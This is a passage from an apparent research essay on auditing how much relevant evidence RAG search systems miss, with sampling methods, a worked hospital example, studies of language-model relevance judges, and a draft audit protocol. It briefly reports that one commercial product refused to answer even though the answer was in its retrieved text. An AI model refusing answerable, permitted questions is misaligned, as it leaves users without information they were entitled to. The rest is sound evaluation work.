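The test is more useful for losses that happen before the search, because these are the same for every question and would only need to be sampled once. An operator could sample 300 files that the parser failed to read, or 300 chunks that a filter deleted, and check how many contain usable text.

Stratified validation fits RAG better because the auditor can concentrate labels where misses are likely. The natural groups are the passages the system retrieved, those only other retrievers find, and everything else. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that an auditor can also divide the excluded pool by retriever score, document type or date, calculate an upper limit for each group, weight the limits by group size, and add them. The result is still a valid guarantee, but a very large group with few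 labels will dominate it.

Another option is to give each item its own chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. The system is more likely to sample items with many views and high risk scores, but every item has some chance. It then weights each sampled item in the estimate to offset its chance of selection.

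A RAG auditor could sample passages by retriever score instead of risk score, but the passages a retriever misses tend to have low scores. If the sample includes a relevant passage that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection, that passage adds 10,000 to the estimated number of misses. Most samples would include no such passage and would make the search look better than it is.

Blind assessment needs the least adaptation. The auditor mixes retrieved and unretrieved passages and hides their ranks, their scores and the system's answer from the assessors. Model assessors need this protection too. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked models to check answers that cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. Given summaries of both standards, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected the problem in 23 of 24 cases. When the researchers added a line from an incomplete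 record that wrongly listed the old standard as in force, it detected the problem in only one case. GPT-5.5's detections fell from 23 to 9 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 17 to 9. Warning the models that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost detections for these three models. The study didn't test relevance assessment, but a model that accepts a faulty record might also accept a retriever's decision to reject a passage.

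Stopping rules matter most for deep research agents, which decide when to stop searching. If agents are like people in this respect, their judgment that they have found enough is unreliable. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, cite an experiment in which most searchers thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, but average recall was 7%. Stopping when recent searches turn up nothing new is also unreliable, as it is in legal review, because the remaining evidence may use different words.

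Lewis and colleagues' rule is sounder. It stops a review once the review has found enough of a hidden sample of relevant documents. For an agent, the rule works only on test questions whose relevant passages someone has already sampled. An operator could use those tests to set a minimum number of searches, but the guarantee wouldn't extend to live questions.

End-to-end recall accounts for relevant documents lost at every stage. Grossman and Cormack distinguish it from the recall of the search alone, and describe a court that confused the two in litigation over hip implants. The court concluded that the process had missed only a modest number of documents. But the search step had an estimated recall of about 60%, so recall after human review must have been lower.

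RAG operators can measure end-to-end losses more easily than lawyers can, because they can follow a known passage from the original file to the prompt. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested part of this by checking, for each failed answer, whether the model hadn't received the evidence or had received it and not used it. In pilot runs, a third of one commercial product's failures were cases where it refused to answer even though the answer was in the retrieved text.

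The answer itself needs a different measure because a good answer doesn't have to use every relevant passage. Hagen and colleagues describe a method in which a person lists the points that an excellent answer must, should or could include, and a language model matches those points to the answer's text. The method works for disputed questions only if the list includes the main objections.

### A worked audit of one question

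In an invented example, a hospital group asks its assistant, "Can we keep using the infusion pumps we bought in 2021?" The index holds 200,000 passages from purchasing files, maintenance records and incident reports. The retriever returns 20 of them, and the assistant says yes.

The auditor first writes down what counts as relevant, including evidence against the pumps. The auditor then runs a keyword search and a second embedding model, using several wordings of the question. These searches find 480 passages that the original search didn't return. The auditor also draws 300 passages at random from the remaining 199,500. An assessor then labels all 800 passages without knowing where each came from.

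| Group | Passages | Labelled | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original search | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Other retrievers | 480 | 480 | 6 |
| Everything else | 199,500 | 300 | 0 |

Counting only the relevant passages that someone has found,

apparent recall = 8 ÷ (8 + 6) = 57%

The empty sample gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.99% on the share of the remaining passages that are relevant, or about 1,980 passages. So

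guaranteed minimum recall = 8 ÷ (8 + 6 + 1,980) = 0.4%

If the labels are correct, the search missed at least six passages, so recall is between 0.4% and 57%. An operator who reported only 57% would present the best possible case as an estimate. Reporting only 0.4% would also be misleading, because a hospital is unlikely to have almost 2,000 undiscovered passages on this question.

Raising the guaranteed minimum to 50% would require ruling out three or more further misses, which would take about 126,000 labels. An assumption can replace some of those labels. Suppose an equipment code shows that 3,000 of the remaining passages come from files on these pumps, and the auditor assumes that all other relevant passages are among them. Finding no relevant passages in a sample of 300 from that group would limit the further misses to 28 and raise the minimum to 19%. The guarantee would fail if a nurse's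 report omitted the code.

The auditor can learn more by testing whether the six missed passages matter. Suppose four of them are nurses' reports of silent alarms on "the blue units", and none contains the words "infusion pump". The auditor runs the answering model ten times with each of three sets of passages:

| Passages given to the model | Answers of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Original 20 | 9 of 10 |
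| Original 20 plus 6 irrelevant passages of similar length | 9 of 10 |
| Original 20 plus the 6 missed passages | 2 of 10 |

The second row shows that extra text alone doesn't change the answer. The auditor records that the search missed evidence that reverses the conclusion, and the hospital can act on this finding without knowing the true recall. If the answer had stayed the same, the missed passages might have been unimportant, or the model might have ignored them. To tell which, the auditor would have to read the answers for any mention of the alarms.

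This also suggests that the elusion test's arithmetic is better applied to a sample of questions than to a sample of passages. If the auditor repeats the procedure on 59 randomly chosen questions and no conclusion changes, then at 95% confidence the procedure would change the conclusion for fewer than 5% of similar questions. The sample can be small because a 5% limit on changed answers may satisfy an operator, whereas a 5% limit on missed passages would be useless. The result doesn't cover evidence that all the retrievers miss, and no published study appears to have tested this design.

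Even without the random passages, 59 questions would need up to 29,500 labels. At the Redgrave study's pace of about 40 documents an hour, that would take roughly 740 hours. An audit on this scale is practical only if language models can do most of the labelling.

### Language models as assessors

The usual argument for model assessors is that they rank search systems in nearly the same order as people do. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites rank correlations of 0.8 or higher, but describes heavy reliance on automated assessment as risky.

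A correct ranking of search systems is weak evidence that the relevance labels behind it are good enough for an audit. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) found that models marked substantially more documents relevant than people did, but did so for all systems alike, which inflates scores without changing the ranking much. The study also tested treating every unlabelled document as irrelevant. Those labels agreed with people's less often than chance would predict, yet the ranking they produced still had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct one on some measures. An auditor needs to know how many passages a search missed, which can't be determined from a ranking of systems.

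Results for a single question are also less reliable than averages across questions. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which model labels and reference labels produced similar overall rankings of systems but agreed less on individual topics.

Direct agreement between models and people is moderate at best. The table uses Cohen's kappa or a similar score, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The table includes *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a public evaluation with long, multi-part questions. *ARHN* (2026) tested passages that a training set had labeled irrelevant but that might contain the answer. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) compared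 short queries with full descriptions of what the searcher wanted.

| Study | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Upadhyay and colleagues | Long questions, best automatic judges | 0.30 to 0.34 |
| *ARHN* | 500 difficult pairs, three model sizes | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* | Web search passages, four small models | 0.16 to 0.42 |
| *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* | One model, short query with examples | 0.44 |
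| *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* | Same model, full description | Over 0.56 |

These scores look less alarming when compared with agreement between human reviewers. Based on the published figures, the expert and the contract reviewers in the Redgrave study had a kappa of about 0.44. The comparison is rough because kappa depends on how common relevant documents are and how many grades assessors can choose from. Several of the models are also small or old by current standards.

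Models tend to err by judging irrelevant passages relevant, and this bias is a bigger problem than the number of errors. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, models making yes-or-no judgments marked 19% to 45% of passages relevant when people had not, and made the opposite error on 2% to 11%. Many of those passages were on the right topic, so the rates would be lower for a random sample of an index. *NormasTCU* likewise found that models agreed with people more often on relevant documents than on irrelevant ones, which make up nearly all of an excluded pool.

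Even a tiny false positive rate can swamp the result when relevant passages are rare. Dobi and colleagues write the share of items that a model marks positive as

measured share = r × true share + f × (1 − true share)

where r is the share of true positives that the model recognizes and f is the share of negatives that it wrongly accepts. If the true share and f are both 0.1%, about half of the items marked positive are errors.

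In principle, an auditor can correct for this:

true share = (measured share − f) ÷ (r − f)

Suppose the model marks 0.11% of the hospital's remaining 199,500 passages relevant and recognizes 90% of the relevant ones. The corrected estimate is about 44 missed passages if f is 0.09%, 22 if f is 0.10%, and zero if f is 0.11%. An auditor would need a very large number of human labels to measure f that precisely. The correction is therefore much better suited to Pinterest's problem, measuring overall rates, than to a search for a handful of passages.

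A safer arrangement is to have the model screen passages and people check every passage it marks relevant. False positives then take time to check but don't distort the count. The model could even screen an entire index of 200,000 passages, much as aiR labelled every document in the Redgrave study. If it wrongly accepted 1% of them, people would have about 2,000 false positives to check, which would take about 50 hours for one question.

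The remaining danger is that the model rejects relevant passages and nobody then sees them. Kochergin and Konovalov's two main judges rejected about 7% of the passage sets that included the labelled source of the answer, though some of those labels may have been wrong. The rate could be much higher for passages with unusual wording. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* found that model judgments are sensitive to shared vocabulary and that shortening a passage tends to lower its grade. If models also underrate passages that use different words from the question, they will tend to miss the same evidence that the retriever misses.

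The auditor cannot rely on the model to flag its doubtful cases, because the models in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* were about as confident when wrong as when right. *LLMs as Assessors* describes the eventual aim of using people only where a model has low confidence, but that would miss the confident errors. People should therefore also check a random sample of the passages that the model rejects.

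Several changes improve the labels. The easiest is to write a full description of what counts as relevant, which an audit needs anyway. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), which tested small programs that a language model writes to grade passages, found that 16 human labels per topic clearly raised agreement and removed most of the bias towards high grades. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. Using the top three keyword results as examples made little difference, so the auditor should choose examples that show where the boundaries between grades lie.

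A control test can identify models that are too lenient when judging whether retrieved passages contain the answer to a question. Kochergin and Konovalov paired questions with passages retrieved for other conversations on the same general subject, which should almost never contain the answer. One model with 14 billion parameters accepted none of the 858 sets and another accepted 4%, while four smaller models accepted 7% to 31%. The test takes almost no human time, but passing it doesn't show that a model can reject passages that are on topic but useless.

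Human labels need checking as well. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if an auditor calibrates a model against one person's labels, the result measures agreement with that person, including any mistakes in the labels. Hagen and colleagues add that a model judge may share the faults of the model that wrote the answer. Using different model families for the two jobs reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

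Current evidence supports using models to find passages that a retriever may have missed and to compare retrievers over many questions. It doesn't support using model labels alone to guarantee a limit on missed passages.

### A draft protocol

The protocol below combines methods from legal review and RAG research. Nobody appears to have tested the full protocol, so the last column shows which parts have some evidence and which are only proposals.

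| Step | What the operator or auditor does | Tested or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Writes down the types of question, what counts as relevant (including opposing evidence) and what result would require changes | Full descriptions improved model labels; the rest is a proposal |
| Freeze | Fixes the index, parser, chunking, retriever, cutoff, prompts and answering model before anyone sees the audit labels | Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove their guarantees under this condition; *Why RAGs Hallucinate* fixed its systems' settings in a test |
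| Log | Keeps the rewritten queries, the top 500 results with scores, the prompt and the answer | *Why RAGs Hallucinate* tested permanent logs of requests and judgments; logging near misses is a proposal |
| Sample | Draws random questions from real use, then labels the retrieved passages, those from other retrievers and a small random remainder; separately samples files and chunks lost before indexing | Legal teams use similar groups; the RAG version is a proposal |
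| Assess | Hides each passage's origin; a model screens, and people check every positive and a sample of negatives | Dobi and colleagues tested model labels with regular human checks; this division of work is a proposal |
| Rerun | Repeats each answer with and without the missed passages, and with irrelevant text | Du tested added evidence, and Ning and Li tested repeated answers; the combination is a proposal |
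| Disclose | Reports apparent and guaranteed recall, the number of changed conclusions and the passages that changed them | Courts have ordered similar disclosures in lawsuits; a proposal for RAG |
| Repeat | Draws a new sample after any change to the frozen parts, and at set intervals as the index grows | The need for new labels follows from the proofs; the timing is a proposal |

The freeze needs enforcing because vendors can change a hosted model without the customer noticing. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* checked one product's model setting before every run and stopped the run if the setting had changed. In a live system, the operator could copy the index for the audit and let the original keep growing. The audit would then describe the copy, so the report should give the date of the copy and the number of documents added to the original since.

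The random remainder can be small, perhaps 50 passages per question. It can't show that recall is good, but it can reveal a gross failure, such as a class of documents that every retriever misses. Most of the labelling effort should go to the other retrievers' results and to the reruns, because these can show that a specific answer is wrong.

Operators will also want to fix the problems they find, and will then need new labels to test the result. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari mention statistical methods that allow repeated looks at the results, but the auditor must choose one before seeing any labels. The simplest approach is to divide the sampled questions in advance into one set for improving the system and another that the developers don't see until the final test.

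A buyer and a vendor are the most likely to agree to such a protocol. The buyer often owns the documents and can make the audit a condition of signing or renewing the contract. If the vendor wants to keep its rankings and prompts secret, an independent assessor could inspect them and report only the results and the missed passages. But neither company suffers directly when the system misses evidence about a patient or a claimant, so both may settle for an easy test.

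A regulator could set a minimum standard for high-stakes uses, such as medical advice or benefit decisions. It could keep its own test questions and replace them after each round, so that vendors couldn't tune their systems to them. It would also need the power to inspect logs, since the answers alone don't show what a retriever missed.

An audit showing that 95% of answers hold up doesn't reveal whether an AI-assisted process was right to reject a particular person's claim. That person would benefit more from a right to see the passages behind the decision, submit documents that the search missed and have the decision rerun with them. This would cost little and wouldn't require anyone to estimate recall. But people can only submit documents they know exist, so an independent assessor should also be able to search the files on their behalf. Courts have sometimes let an opponent's reviewers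 read part of what a search excluded, but an equivalent right for people affected by RAG systems is only a proposal.
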